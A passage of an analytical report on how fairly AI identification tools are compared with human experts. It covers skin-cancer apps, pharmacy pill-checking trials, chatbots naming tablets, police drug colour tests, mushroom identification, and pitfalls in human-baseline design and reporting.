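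Both products also exclude palms and soles. NICE notes that people from Black and Asian ethnic groups are more likely to have lesions there, and that these lesions carry a higher risk of cancer. A good result on darker skin elsewhere on the body would not apply to lesions on the palms and soles.

AI does not necessarily fail on darker skin. *Artificial intelligence for skin cancer detection and classification for clinical environment* describes an app by Pangti and colleagues that recognises 40 types of skin lesion. Its first answer was right 76.9 percent of the time on stored images and 75.1 percent in a clinical study of patients of colour. But these figures measure overall accuracy, and an app that does well on common rashes can still miss melanomas.

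### Each product under the other's comparator

The table applies each study's error rates to a hypothetical group of 1,000 people with suspicious lesions, 60 of whom have skin cancer, the usual share among urgent NHS referrals.

| Who decides | Source of the rates | Cancers missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary care doctors | DermaSensor study | 10 | 431 |
| DermaSensor | DermaSensor study | 3 | 745 |
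| Dermatologists face to face | DERM-003 | 4 | 212 |
| DERM | DERM-003 | 2 | 517 |
| Remote dermatologists | DERM-005 | 2 | 264 |
| DERM | DERM-005 | 4 | 251 |

DermaSensor would probably not have satisfied NICE as a stand-alone triage tool, although comparisons between the studies are rough because they enrolled different patients. It would miss about as many cancers as the dermatologists but flag roughly three times as many harmless lesions. The NHS wants DERM to free up dermatologists' time. DermaSensor would clear about 20 percent of patients, compared with about 70 percent for the dermatologists.

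DERM would easily have met the FDA's two main criteria. Its sensitivity was 94 to 96 percent, compared with 83.0 percent for the primary care doctors, and the sum of its sensitivity and specificity was far above 100 percent. Its false alarms would not have counted against it, even in DERM-003, where its specificity was lower than the American and Australian doctors'.

DERM, however, should be compared with a specialist, because every patient it assesses has already been referred, so the primary care doctor has missed none of their cancers. Without DERM, a specialist would look at the lesion next and might have caught any cancer that DERM clears. DermaSensor is used before referral, when the alternative is the primary care doctor's unaided judgement. The FDA and NICE therefore chose different comparators on the same principle, each comparing the AI with the person who would otherwise decide.

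Evidence from primary care can still mislead, because the doctors' baseline depends heavily on the test. In the DermaSensor study, doctors caught 83.0 percent of high-risk lesions, all of which they had already picked out as suspicious. In two follow-up studies, other primary care doctors judged photographs and caught about 70 percent of melanomas. In the 2025 meta-analysis, the figure was 49.5 percent. A device with a sensitivity of 75 percent would fall short of the first baseline but exceed the other two.

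A regulator should also count false alarms. In a randomised trial in English primary care, GPs who used MoleMate, an earlier aid, were as accurate as those who gave routine care, but they referred more patients.

The next version of DERM may need another comparator. Skin Analytics (2026) announced in June that DERM Zero was certified for use on a standard smartphone. If people use it at home, some of them would otherwise have seen a GP and others no one. DERM's results on lesions that a GP has already referred cannot show how well it will perform at home.

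## How often people and AI misidentify medicines and street drugs

A clear photograph can be enough to identify a genuine medicine, but it cannot show what a street drug contains. Three tasks need separate baselines. A pharmacist checks that the tablets in a bottle match the prescription. A nurse or a worried parent wants to identify a loose tablet. Someone who bought a tablet on the street wants to know what is in it.

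Looking at a product can be enough for the first two tasks if the product is genuine. Manufacturers give each product a colour and shape, and often a score line for breaking the tablet and an imprint of letters or numbers. Together, these features usually identify one drug and strength. But a counterfeiter can press the same imprint into a tablet of the same colour and shape. *Artificial intelligence for medication recognition and safety* (Sachin and Karthikeyan, 2026), a review of 91 studies, warns that recognising a medicine does not confirm that it is authentic.

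Suppose 1,000 tablets sold as oxycodone include 300 visually perfect copies that contain fentanyl, a much stronger opioid. Someone who flags 40 percent of the tablets by eye will, on average, flag 40 percent of the copies and 40 percent of the genuine tablets. Their sensitivity (the share of copies flagged) is then 40 percent, and their specificity (the share of genuine tablets not flagged) is 60 percent. Whatever share they flag, the two will average a total of 100 percent, the same as for random guessing, and neither training nor a better AI model can raise that total. Many actual counterfeits are sloppy, and a careful viewer can catch those but can't tell the good ones from genuine tablets.

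### Errors at the pharmacy

Um and colleagues pooled 62 studies in *Dispensing error rates in pharmacy* (2024) and found a dispensing error rate of 1.6 percent, although single studies ranged from 0 to 33.3 percent. *The Dispensing Error Rate in an App-Based, Semaglutide-Supported Weight-Loss Service* attributes this range mainly to differences in what researchers divide the errors by, such as items, doses or patients. If each item has an independent 1.6 percent chance of an error, a patient who collects ten items has a 15 percent chance of at least one error.

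Many dispensing errors also have nothing to do with telling tablets apart. *Medication errors in community pharmacies* (El Hajj, Asiri and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 73 studies. The highest North American error rate was 24 percent, from a 1995 study of 100 prescriptions. Labelling errors were the most common kind in that study, and only 4 of the 24 errors could have harmed the patient. The lowest rate was 0.075 percent, or 16 errors in 21,252 prescriptions.

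The share of errors that could cause harm also varies. Researchers in a British study found errors in 3.3 percent of 2,859 items and rated 67 percent of the errors minor, 32 percent moderate and 1 percent severe. In a study in Jordan, researchers rated 8.6 percent of a sample of errors serious. Actual harm seems to be rarer. Among more than 14,000 British incident reports from 2005 to 2010, 92.3 percent described no harm and 0.2 percent described severe harm or death.

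Near misses, errors that staff notice before the patient gets the medicine, give indirect evidence of how well pharmacies check their own work. Staff at 35 British pharmacies recorded 22.3 near misses and 4.0 errors that reached patients per 10,000 items, so they caught about 85 percent of recorded errors. In a Danish study, the rates were 2.4 and 1.4 per 10,000 prescriptions, or about 63 percent caught. Both percentages are probably too high, because errors that nobody notices aren't counted. The 35 pharmacies recorded a combined rate of 0.26 percent, while the researchers who compared prescriptions with the dispensed medicines found 3.3 percent.

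### The University of Michigan trials

Researchers at the University of Michigan have tested the visual check separately from the rest of the pharmacist's work. In *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Helpfulness and Uncertainty on Cognitive Interactions with Pharmacists* (Tsai, Kim and colleagues, 2025), the pharmacist compares the contents of a filled bottle with a close-up picture of the right medicine, then accepts or rejects the bottle.

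In a trial reported in *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists' Reaction Time and Decision-Making* (Lester, Rowell and colleagues, 2025), 30 pharmacists checked photographs of medicine bottles, each judging 100 bottles without AI and 100 with it. About a quarter of the bottles held the wrong medicine. Without AI, the pharmacists rejected 81.2 percent of the bottles with the wrong medicine and accepted 94.6 percent of those with the right one.

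That may understate how well pharmacists do at work, where most can still handle the bottle. The team also selected some pictures from those its AI had misidentified, which may be hard for people too. In an earlier simulation cited in *Performance evaluation of a prescription medication image classification model*, pharmacists caught 88.2 to 94.2 percent of wrong fills.

These figures allow a rough estimate of what a second check could add. If two pharmacists each miss 18.8 percent of wrong fills and their errors are unrelated, both will miss only 3.5 percent, and at least one will reject about 10.5 percent of correct fills. The benefit would be smaller in practice, because the second pharmacist is likely to confuse the same white tablets as the first.

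The Michigan AI was trained on about 433,000 photographs taken at one mail-order pharmacy. It identifies the right product 98.5 percent of the time, but the researchers picked extra cases that it got wrong, so its accuracy in the trial was 79 percent. Half the pharmacists saw only whether the imprint, colour, shape and score line matched, and the other half also saw how certain the AI was. The table combines the results for good and bad advice.

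| Help | Wrong fills caught | Right fills accepted | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.2% | 94.6% | 91.3% |
| AI without uncertainty | 90.5% | 95.4% | 94.2% |
| AI with uncertainty | 95.0% | 92.4% | 93.1% |

Pharmacists whose AI hid its uncertainty were the most accurate overall, but they missed nearly twice as many wrong fills as pharmacists who could see the uncertainty. If 100 of 10,000 bottles were wrong, pharmacists who saw the uncertainty would catch 4 or 5 more of them but reject about 295 more correctly filled bottles. Showing the uncertainty is therefore worthwhile if dispensing a wrong medicine is more than about 65 times as bad as an unnecessary second look. The gain over unaided pharmacists is less certain, because they judged a different set of pictures.

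The AI could indicate uncertainty but could not decline to answer, and it was never tested on an unfamiliar product. *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists’ Trust in Automated Pill Recognition* (Kim, Rowell and colleagues, 2026) used the same kind of model with 50 pharmacists, and its test pictures came from the same collection of 352 product codes as the training pictures. In 93 percent of its errors, the AI confused two products of the same colour and shape.

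A tablet the AI wasn't trained on may cause less trouble when the AI is checking a filled prescription than when it has to identify the tablet. The AI must assign the tablet one of the 352 codes, but it approves the bottle only if that code matches the prescription. In three of the cases that Lester and colleagues used, the AI misidentified a tablet that didn't match the prescription but still correctly advised rejecting it. A new product at the pharmacy is a bigger problem, because the AI would advise rejecting every correctly filled bottle of it until someone retrained the model.

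### Naming a loose tablet

A loose tablet comes without a prescription or a reference picture, so the pharmacists' scores are not a baseline for identifying one. For a fair baseline, researchers would give nurses, poison-centre staff and lay users the tablet itself, let them use their usual resources, such as an online imprint database, and accept "I don't know" as an answer.

AI models depend heavily on the imprint. The sorting machine in *CNN-Based Automatic Tablet Classification Using a Vibration-Controlled Bowl Feeder* identified 88.8 percent of tablets correctly, but its error rate rose to as much as 55 percent when the imprint was worn or facing away from the camera. Sachin and Karthikeyan describe an older system that had to recognise 1,000 kinds of tablet. Its first answer was right 52.7 percent of the time when it was shown one side of the tablet and 73.7 percent when it was shown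 both, so photographing only one side may leave out the most useful evidence.

In *Identification of kidney-related medications using AI from self-captured pill images*, versions of GPT-4 named 22 of 25 medicines correctly in tests from December 2023 to August 2024. They misread the imprints of the same three every time, so asking again would not have revealed the mistakes. Because the tests covered only 25 medicines, the models' long-run accuracy could be from about 69 to 97 percent. These models are also now old.

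A journalist's experience suggests that the problem persisted in March 2026. *One pill, three chatbots, four answers* (Digital Health Insights, 2026) reports that the journalist's tablets were white and round instead of brown and oblong, and that ChatGPT confidently matched their imprint to ibuprofen. Three chatbots gave four different answers about one tablet, so at least three of the answers were wrong. One tablet is not enough to estimate an error rate, but a chatbot could avoid this kind of mistake by checking the imprint against a database.

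Frontier models also have trouble reading the medicines listed on a prescription. *RxScribe Bench* (2026) tested GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Muse Spark 1.2 and Claude Opus 5 on 200 images of Indian outpatient prescriptions. All four scored 20 to 29 points lower on the table of medicines than on the rest of the sheet. A tool that identified every tablet correctly could still approve the wrong one if it misread the prescription.

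Specialised systems often do much worse on pictures from a new source. Sachin and Karthikeyan report that one commercial system found and identified 95.1 percent of the tablets in the developers' images, but 71.4 percent of those in outside clinical images. The test included pictures from three hospitals. University of Pécs' *AI can be a great help in medication identification* quotes one of the researchers as saying that every system needs local testing. Another model scored 96 percent on one collection and 60 percent on a second, which had more kinds of tablet and only about seven pictures of each.

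Few of the 91 studies tested tablets that were missing from the training data. In one that did, the AI matched tablets to the patient's prescription, and its score fell only from 68.7 to 65.6 on kinds of tablet it had not been trained on. The prescription narrows the possible matches, but a parent who finds a tablet on the floor may not have a prescription to check.

Chu, Tarroni and Li (2026), in *Evaluating Few-Shot Pill Recognition Under Visual Domain Shift*, gave their models one, five or ten labelled examples of each new tablet. One example was enough for the models to tell the tablets apart reliably, but they only had to choose among five kinds. The models failed to detect many overlapping tablets, so they could miss an extra dose in a pill organiser. *A dataset of medication images with instance segmentation masks* (2026) found that models missed fewer overlapping tablets when trained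 on realistic pictures of several tablets together.

### Colour tests for street drugs

Police in the United States often test suspected drugs with a kit that changes colour when it reacts with certain chemicals. The chemicals that the cocaine test detects also occur in dozens of legal substances, according to the Wilson Center for Science and Justice's *False Positive*. Straight Arrow News' *This field drug test confused bird poop for cocaine* reports that food, medicines and bird droppings can set it off. Reason Foundation's *Study estimates that 30,000 people are arrested each year* adds that heat and humidity affect the result and that officers have to judge the colour by eye.

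The Quattrone Center at the University of Pennsylvania estimates that about 773,000 US drug arrests a year involve these tests, and that around 30,000 of the people arrested, or about 4 percent, have no illegal drugs. The centre has also documented false-positive rates of 15 to 38 percent, but says the true error rate is unknown.

These figures can all be correct because, as with moles, the share of positive results that are wrong depends on how common the target is, which here means the proportion of samples that are illegal drugs. Suppose a kit detects 95 percent of illegal drugs and wrongly flags 20 percent of legal substances. If 900 of 1,000 samples are illegal drugs, the kit gives 855 correct positives and 20 false ones, so about 2 percent of the positives are wrong. If only 500 are illegal drugs, it gives 475 correct positives and 100 false ones, so about 17 percent are wrong.

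Manufacturers of colour tests print on the packaging that a laboratory must confirm any result, but Reason Foundation says this usually does not happen before an arrest or a guilty plea. Straight Arrow News reports an estimate that over 90 percent of people charged based on these tests accept plea deals, because they cannot wait in jail for the laboratory result. Colorado no longer allows misdemeanour drug arrests based only on a colour test.

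The worst error for someone who has been arrested is a false alarm, while someone about to take a drug is most at risk when a test misses a dangerous substance. For example, a colour test can correctly detect cocaine without revealing fentanyl in the same powder.

### When a chemical test is available

Chemical methods measure something that a photograph cannot record. They differ in speed and in what they can miss.

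| Method | What it measures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Eyesight or a photo app | Colour, shape and imprint | Cannot detect a perfect copy |
| Colour test | Reaction with a group of chemicals | Legal substances can react too |
| Spectrometer with machine learning | How the sample absorbs or scatters light | Can miss small amounts and unfamiliar substances |
| Laboratory analysis | The separate chemicals in the sample | Slow, and often unavailable when someone must decide |

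A portable spectrometer shines light on the sample, and software compares the resulting pattern with those of known substances. Machine learning can help separate the overlapping patterns in a mixture, but it cannot recover a signal that the instrument did not pick up. If a 100-milligram tablet contains 1 milligram of fentanyl, the other ingredients may mask the fentanyl's signal. Developers therefore need to test such a system on laboratory-confirmed samples that contain drugs in the small amounts people encounter.

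An AI that identified street tablets from photographs could outperform every pharmacist and still be unsafe to rely on, because photographs are the wrong evidence for both. It should be compared with the best chemical test the user can get before deciding. People can still provide a useful baseline for reading a spectrometer's output, because a trained technician and the software can interpret the same measurements and a laboratory can check their answers.

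Someone with a tablet tonight cannot use a laboratory result that arrives next week. The realistic alternative may be a colour test or not taking the tablet. Not taking it is safer than trusting a photograph, but may be very hard for someone who is dependent on the drug. Even so, eyesight is a poor baseline, because an app that is more accurate than the human eye may still be unable to detect a well-made counterfeit.

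In some fields, human judgement remains a useful baseline even where a chemical or laboratory test exists. The rapid test for amatoxins does not detect other mushroom poisons, so an inspector's judgement still matters. Doctors cannot biopsy every mole, so a dermatologist's visual judgement of which ones to remove remains a sensible baseline. Pharmacists cannot dissolve every tablet they dispense to test it, but as long as their supply is genuine, they only need to identify the product in the bottle, and they can usually do that by looking carefully.

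## Whether people and AI were given the same test

In the Michigan trials, pharmacists judged photographs of bottles that most of them could have handled at work. The AI lost no information, because it only ever receives photographs. Many comparisons between people and AI contain similar mismatches. Using photographs usually favours the AI, while people tend to have the advantage if they can skip hard items and the AI has to answer every one.

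### Photograph or specimen

A photograph leaves out much of what a mushroom inspector can check on a fresh specimen. Royal Botanic Gardens Victoria's *Fungi Identifications*, a guide for people who want a fungus named, warns that photographs are often not enough to identify many groups formally. Identifying some fungi requires a microscope or genetic analysis.

AI also identifies fungi more accurately when it has information beyond the photograph. When Picek and colleagues added the habitat to the photographs in FungiTastic, a model's accuracy rose by 2.3 percentage points. Adding the material the fungus grew on raised it by 1.2 points, and adding the month raised it by 0.9. A test without such details therefore understates how well both people and AI would do in the field.

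Two Cochrane reviews suggest that doctors are much less accurate at diagnosing melanoma from a picture of a mole than in person. They measure accuracy with the diagnostic odds ratio, which multiplies the odds of flagging a melanoma by the odds of passing a harmless mole. With the naked eye, the ratio was 8.5 times as high in person as from images, according to *How accurate is visual inspection of skin lesions with the naked eye*. With a dermatoscope, it was 4.6 times as high, according to *Dermoscopy, with and without visual inspection, for the diagnosis of melanoma* (2018).

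Suppose a doctor catches 90 percent of melanomas in person with a specificity of 80 percent. At the same specificity, a gap of 8.5 would mean catching only about 51 percent from ordinary photographs, and a gap of 4.6 would mean catching about 66 percent from dermatoscope pictures. The estimate for ordinary photographs is very uncertain, since the data are consistent with anything from 26 to 76 percent. The in-person and image studies also covered different patients, so the gap may not be due entirely to the pictures.

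For other skin cancers, it may matter less whether doctors judge from a picture or in person. The review of basal and squamous cell cancers in *From the Cochrane Library* found no clear difference between the two settings. *Impact of Diagnostic Confidence, Perceived Difficulty, and Clinical Experience* cites a study in which doctors who judged dermatoscope pictures remotely had about the same sensitivity as in person but lower specificity.

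All 53 comparisons in *A systematic review and meta-analysis of artificial intelligence versus clinicians* used dermatoscope pictures, ordinary photographs or both. If working from pictures lowers doctors' accuracy as much as the melanoma reviews suggest, an AI that outperforms doctors in such a comparison could still be less accurate than the same doctors examining patients in a clinic.

A study of bumblebees avoided the problem of different patients by using the same insects twice. *Quantifying effectiveness and best practices for bumblebee identification from photographs* (Colgan, Hatfield and colleagues, 2024) compared expert identifications of 561 bees from photographs with independent identifications of the preserved specimens. The experts named 88 percent of the bees from photographs and 98 percent from specimens. The names they gave were wrong about equally often, 2.7 percent of the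 time for photographs and 2.5 percent for specimens. The photographs mainly made the experts decline more often, and they would presumably have made more mistakes if they had had to name every bee.

Whether human inspectors should also be limited to photographs depends on what the AI would replace. Norway's online inspectors already work from phone pictures, so an app that competed with them should get the same pictures. An app that competed with a Swiss inspection station should be compared with inspectors who have the whole basket, even though the app sees only photographs. The inputs would differ, but the comparison would match the choice foragers have. Giving both sides identical photographs would instead measure who is better at identifying mushrooms from pictures.

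The Swiss inspectors' examination would make a good test on real specimens. Under VAPKO (2023) rules, candidates have 25 minutes to name 70 kinds of fresh mushroom and classify each as edible, not edible or poisonous, which leaves about 21 seconds per mushroom. They need 50 points out of 70, but anyone who fails to recognise a species on a list of particularly dangerous mushrooms fails the whole examination. The examiners may forgive a mix-up between two closely related species on the list. Another part of the examination uses mushrooms as foragers bring them in, some mouldy or missing the base of the stem.

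An evaluator could ask a layperson to photograph the same mushrooms for an app, then score the app by the same rules. An app that named 90 percent of them would easily exceed the pass mark for names, but it would still fail if it labeled a death cap edible.

### When people can decline and the AI cannot

Suppose an expert looks at 100 mushrooms, names 60 and gets 57 right. An AI has to name all 100 and gets 80 right. Which did better depends on how the evaluator treats the 40 mushrooms the expert declined to name.

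| Scoring rule | Expert | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Declined items count as wrong | 57 of 100 (57%) | 80 of 100 (80%) |
| Only named items count | 57 of 60 (95%) | 80 of 100 (80%) |
| The AI keeps only its 60 most confident answers | 57 of 60 (95%) | 56 of 60 (93%) |

Counting declined items as wrong favours the AI, because it scores a sensible "I don't know" the same as a confident mistake. Leaving them out favours the expert, who has skipped the hardest mushrooms while the AI had to attempt them. To compare the two at the same coverage (the share of items each one names), the evaluator ranks the AI's answers by its confidence and keeps the top 60. In this example, 56 of those are right, compared with 24 of the other 40. The AI's apparent deficit shrinks from 15 points to less than 2, a difference of one mushroom.

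The expert's 60 mushrooms and the AI's 60 can be different. Scoring the AI on the expert's selection would bring back some of the bias, because the expert chose mushrooms that were easy to name. The method also works only if the AI is right more often when it is more confident. The evaluator should count how many of each side's mistakes involved deadly mushrooms, because missing 3 deadly mushrooms would be much worse than mixing up edible species 4 times.

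A study at the Belgian Poison Centre shows how quickly coverage and accuracy can move in opposite directions. Moens, Van Baelen and colleagues (2022), in *The identification of mushrooms from pictures by mycologists*, ran callers' photographs of 162 mushrooms through an online identification tool and counted an answer only if the tool was at least 66.7 percent certain. The tool named 13 mushrooms, 10 of them correctly. After the team resized the pictures, it named 51, of which 27 were correct. Coverage had risen from 8 to 31 percent, while accuracy had fallen from 77 to 53 percent. (The study's separate figures for toxic and non-toxic mushrooms add up to 33 correct names instead of 27, which would make the second accuracy 65 percent.)

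The resized pictures included 63 toxic mushrooms. The tool confidently named 18 of them, and 8 of those names belonged to non-toxic or edible species. Its dangerous-miss rate was 44 percent of the toxic mushrooms it named, or 13 percent of all the toxic mushrooms. The lower figure is right only if callers who get no answer assume they should not eat the mushroom.

Experts may also decline to answer more often than other people. In *Species identification by experts and non-experts*, Austen, Bindemann and colleagues (2016) asked 7 bumblebee experts and 40 other people whether pairs of field-guide drawings showed the same species. Every group was right in 54 to 57 percent of trials. The experts answered "don't know" in 11 percent of trials, and the others in fewer than 5 percent. Leaving those answers out raises the experts' score from 56 to 63 percent. Because the study had only seven experts,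 their higher rate of "don't know" answers could be due to chance.

The drawings may also have kept the experts from using most of what they knew. On average, the experts could name about 21 species from memory, compared with fewer than one for the other participants, but this hardly helped them compare two drawings without a live insect or a habitat. A developer whose AI scored 65 percent could have claimed that it beat bumblebee experts, but only at a task that experts rarely do.

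### Test sets with too many harmful items

Researchers often include a high share of dangerous items in test sets, because otherwise they would have to collect thousands of harmless ones to get enough dangerous ones. In the 2018 dermatoscope review, melanomas made up 21 percent of the lesions in image studies and 7 percent in studies of patients seen in person. In the naked-eye review, the share ranged from 1 to 50 percent across studies of referred lesions.

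A test set with a larger share of deadly mushrooms than people will find in use favours whichever side flags more mushrooms as deadly. Suppose an AI has a sensitivity of 95 percent and a specificity of 80 percent, while an expert has a sensitivity of 75 percent and a specificity of 97 percent. The evaluator tests both on 1,000 mushrooms, half of them deadly. In the wood where people will use the AI, only 20 in 1,000 mushrooms are deadly.

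To convert the result, the evaluator multiplies the number of deadly mushrooms by the sensitivity and the number of safe ones by the specificity, which gives the right answers of each kind. The share of warnings that are correct is

sensitivity × prevalence / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

| | Test set: 500 of 1,000 deadly | Wood: 20 of 1,000 deadly |
|---|---|---|
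| AI: all answers correct | 87.5% | 80.3% |
| Expert: all answers correct | 86.0% | 96.6% |
| AI: warnings correct | 83% | 9% |
| Expert: warnings correct | 96% | 34% |

The AI is 1.5 percentage points more accurate than the expert on the test but 16 points less accurate in the wood, although each has the same error rates in both settings. In the wood, the expert misses 5 of the 20 deadly mushrooms and raises about 29 false alarms, while the AI misses 1 and raises 196. Despite its lower accuracy there, the AI does less harm if one miss is worse than about 42 false alarms. Evaluators should therefore convert both sets of results to the prevalence of deadly mushrooms that users will face before they add up the harm.

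The conversion assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same outside the test, and they may not. In a Cochrane review, doctors who were first to examine a suspicious lesion caught 92.4 percent of melanomas, with a specificity of 79.7 percent. For lesions that doctors had referred and then selected for removal, the figures were 76.7 and 95.7 percent. It is unclear from the review whether the lesions, the doctors or the definition of a positive result explained the difference.

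People may also become more suspicious when they notice that half the items are harmful, and then catch more of them but also raise more false alarms. An AI with a fixed cut-off doesn't adjust this way. A better design would mix a few known harmful items into a stream of ordinary ones without telling participants how many there are. This takes longer because participants have to look at many harmless items.

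### Labels from the same kind of expert

If 5 percent of the labels in a mushroom test are wrong, an AI that identifies every mushroom correctly will score 95 percent, while an expert who makes exactly the same mistakes as the people who wrote the labels will score 100 percent. Labels from experts therefore favour experts with the same training, and they can also favour an AI that learned the same mistakes from those experts' labels.

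Wrong labels distort sensitivity far more when harmful items are rare. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 mushrooms are deadly and the labellers mislabel 5 percent of each kind. They label 1 deadly mushroom safe and 49 safe ones deadly, so 68 mushrooms are labelled deadly. A perfect AI warns about only the 19 of those 68 that really are deadly, so its measured sensitivity is 28 percent. With 500 deadly mushrooms it would be 95 percent. Real labellers would not call one in 20 safe mushrooms deadly, since most common edible species look nothing like a death cap. Their mistakes are more likely to involve the lookalikes that the test is meant to cover.

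In the Belgian study, a mycologist who saw the same photographs supplied the correct answers, so the mycologist could not be marked wrong. Moens and colleagues concluded that their results confirm the added value of mycologists, but the design allowed no other result. Skin studies have a similar problem when nobody takes a biopsy. *Store-and-Forward Teledermatology for Assessing Skin Cancer in 2023* notes that the diagnosis of a dermatologist who saw the patient in person is then often treated as correct, which biases the comparison against dermatologists who judge pictures remotely. The comparison would also be biased against an AI that judged the same pictures.

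In the bumblebee study, experts identified 486 bees from both photographs and specimens, and the two identifications differed for 24. Treating the specimen labels as correct would have given an error rate of 4.9 percent for photographs. Colgan and colleagues sent 23 of the disputed specimens to another expert, who agreed with the original specimen label for 11, with the photograph label for 10 and with neither for 2. This second check lowered the estimated error rate for photographs to 2.7 percent.

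They did not recheck the 462 bees on which both identifications agreed, so any mistake that both experts made would have gone unnoticed. DNA analysis of every item would solve this, but it would cost less to have experts recheck all the disputed items and a random sample of the rest, without knowing which answers came from the AI. Melanoma tests need the same precaution because pathologists often disagree.

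### How evaluators report human baselines

Language researchers ran into these problems years ago, when AI systems began to top the rankings on tests of reading and reasoning. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Tedeschi, Bos and colleagues, 2023) examined SuperGLUE, a set of ten such tests. The best systems had beaten the human score on six of them. On nearly all ten, people had answered only a sample of the questions the systems answered. On one test of yes-or-no questions, they had answered 100, or 3 percent of the total.

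The people were also not always well chosen or motivated. On one test, the organisers paid crowdworkers an average of 3.60 dollars an hour. On another, people got 18.2 percent of the answers wrong, and Tedeschi and colleagues thought the pay, which was unknown, might explain this. They contrasted these tests with chess, where IBM's Deep Blue had to play Garry Kasparov. They also found wrong and ambiguous labels. These can favour AI, because a system may learn accidental patterns that link questions to the expected answers, while a person who reasons correctly is marked wrong.

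The 2023 scores did not show that AI systems could beat people in a fair version of these tests. Today's models are far stronger, and many would probably do so.

Reports on tests that use images also often omit the conditions under which people were tested. Of the 101 reports that Kang and colleagues checked, 49 gave a human baseline. Of those 49, only one stated a time limit for the people and only one gave the screen resolution. Kang and colleagues stress that the other human scores may come from careful studies, but readers cannot tell.

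In Kang and colleagues' experiment, viewing conditions changed human accuracy by as much as 24 points on one of the ten tests. The published human score on V\*, a test of finding small details in large pictures, was 98.95 percent. Their participants reached only 60.6 percent under the best conditions, on a version with two possible answers, where guessing gives 50 percent. They had unlimited time but could not zoom in, and some of the details may have been too small to see. On one V\* question, 13 of 14 AI models of the most common type answered correctly, while at most 2 of 5 people did under any condition.

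A dermatologist who has to judge a mole at a fixed size on a laptop might score lower than an AI for the same reason. Kang and colleagues recommend letting people zoom when details matter, or stating that the display limited people's scores. They also recommend showing people the question first, giving them as much time as they want, and using the same answer options for people and AI. When Kang and colleagues restored the original two to five options, human accuracy fell by 16 to 21 points. Asking inspectors whether a mushroom is edible while an AI has to pick one of 2,000 species names would create a much larger mismatch.

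### Testing people and AI together

Even a fair comparison between a person and an AI does not show how much the AI would help a person who also looks at the item. Suppose an inspector misses 10 of 100 deadly mushrooms. One AI misses 5, all of which the inspector also misses. Another AI misses 10, but the inspector catches all of them. If people eat a mushroom only when both the inspector and the AI clear it, they would eat 5 deadly mushrooms with the first AI and none with the second.

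| | Misses alone | Misses with the inspector |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector | 10 | – |
| AI with the inspector's blind spots | 5 | 5 |
| AI with different blind spots | 10 | 0 |

The AI that misses 5 would score better on a separate test, but the other one would be more useful at an inspection station. The example leaves out false alarms, which usually increase when either the inspector or the AI can reject a mushroom, and it assumes that the AI's answer does not sway the inspector.

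People and AI seem to make partly different mistakes. Each of the 20 models that Kang and colleagues tested correctly answered between 32 and 71 of the 960 questions that most participants got wrong under the best viewing conditions. The best botanist and the best AI in the 2018 plant contest also failed on mostly different plants.

Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that AI researchers should measure how much better people do with an AI, rather than mainly whether it can replace them. They point out that current tests mostly reward confident, definitive answers and seldom give credit for asking a question or admitting uncertainty. Both skills are valuable in a mushroom app, where asking for a picture of the stem base may prevent more poisonings than making a slightly better guess. They also cite research in which people and an AI did worse together after the AI was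 made more accurate, because people found it harder to predict when it would be wrong.

The obvious objection is cost, since every new version of an AI would need new participants. Kulveit and colleagues propose cheap tests of the AI alone for screening, simulated users during development, and real participants only when a system is close to release. They acknowledge that simulated users probably show less bias and fatigue than real people do.

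A joint test also has to involve the kind of people who will use the tool. The Michigan trials tested pharmacists with and without AI, which is appropriate for a pharmacy tool. Most people who photograph a mushroom have no inspector with them, so a mushroom app should be tested with foragers. Testing it with inspectors would reveal little about how safe it is for foragers to use. Tests of the AI alone are still useful because they can show whether a bad joint result came from the AI's answers or from what people did with them.

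### What a fair report must state

*STREAM (ChemBio)*, the reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, sets out most of what readers need to know about a human baseline. At a minimum, a report should give the number of participants, their qualifications, their scores, their time limit and the resources they could use, such as the internet. For full marks, it should also explain how the evaluators recruited and motivated participants, how long participants actually spent, how uncertain the scores are and how the human test differed from the AI's. If there is no human baseline, the report should explain why and offer some other comparison.

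*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked three spring 2025 reports on leading AI models against the standard and found noticeable gaps. It suggested that companies could easily close some of these gaps by copying each other's best practices.

STREAM does not specifically cover whether people could decline to answer, but a report on dangerous lookalikes has to include this. The examples in the table come from an imaginary comparison between a mushroom app and inspectors.

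| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Who the people were | 12 certified inspectors, each with at least five seasons at a station |
| How the evaluators recruited them | An email to all 90 inspectors in the region; the first 12 volunteers took part, for a fixed fee |
| What they saw | The fresh mushroom and a note of where it grew; the app got the same note and three phone photographs |
| How much time they had | Up to two minutes per mushroom; half the answers took less than 25 seconds |
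| Whether they could abstain | Yes, as could the app; inspectors declined 8 percent of the mushrooms and the app 11 percent |
| How much they varied | Each inspector's misses and false alarms, ranging from 0 to 6 misses among 200 deadly mushrooms |

How the inspectors were recruited matters because the first 12 volunteers may be keener and more skilled than the other 78 inspectors, which would make the baseline too strict. Knowing only that the 12 missed 3 mushrooms on average, a reader could not tell whether an app that missed 4 did worse than all of them or better than several.

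Years of experience cannot replace individual scores as a measure of accuracy. Austen, Bindemann and colleagues (2018), in *Species identification by conservation practitioners using online images*, asked people with a British licence to survey great crested newts to sort and name online pictures of newts. All of them recognised the native species, but they often disagreed about the pictures, and the more experienced surveyors were no more accurate than the rest.

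## How users act on an AI identification

Even a fair test of an AI measures only how often its answers are wrong. The number of people harmed by those answers also depends on who uses the tool, whether they believe it, and what they would have done without it. A tool that misses 5 percent of deadly mushrooms does no harm to foragers who have an inspector check every harvest anyway, but it could kill beginners who cook whatever it labels edible.

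An identification app can be dangerous when someone is deciding whether to eat a plant, but useful after they have eaten it. Poison Control's *Plant Identification Help*, an American advice page for suspected poisonings, suggests the app PictureThis to people who don't know a plant's name, although the service is "hesitant to rely on a plant-identification app alone". These people have already eaten or touched the plant, so a wrong name can no longer lead them to eat it, though it could still delay treatment.

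### Experienced foragers and newcomers

For each group of users, the number of poisonings that a tool adds is

users × deadly mushrooms found per user × (share eaten with the tool − share eaten without it)

A negative result means that the tool prevents poisonings. The share of poisonous mushrooms that people eat when using the tool can differ from the tool's miss rate, because users may reject a mushroom that the tool identifies as safe or eat one that it flags.

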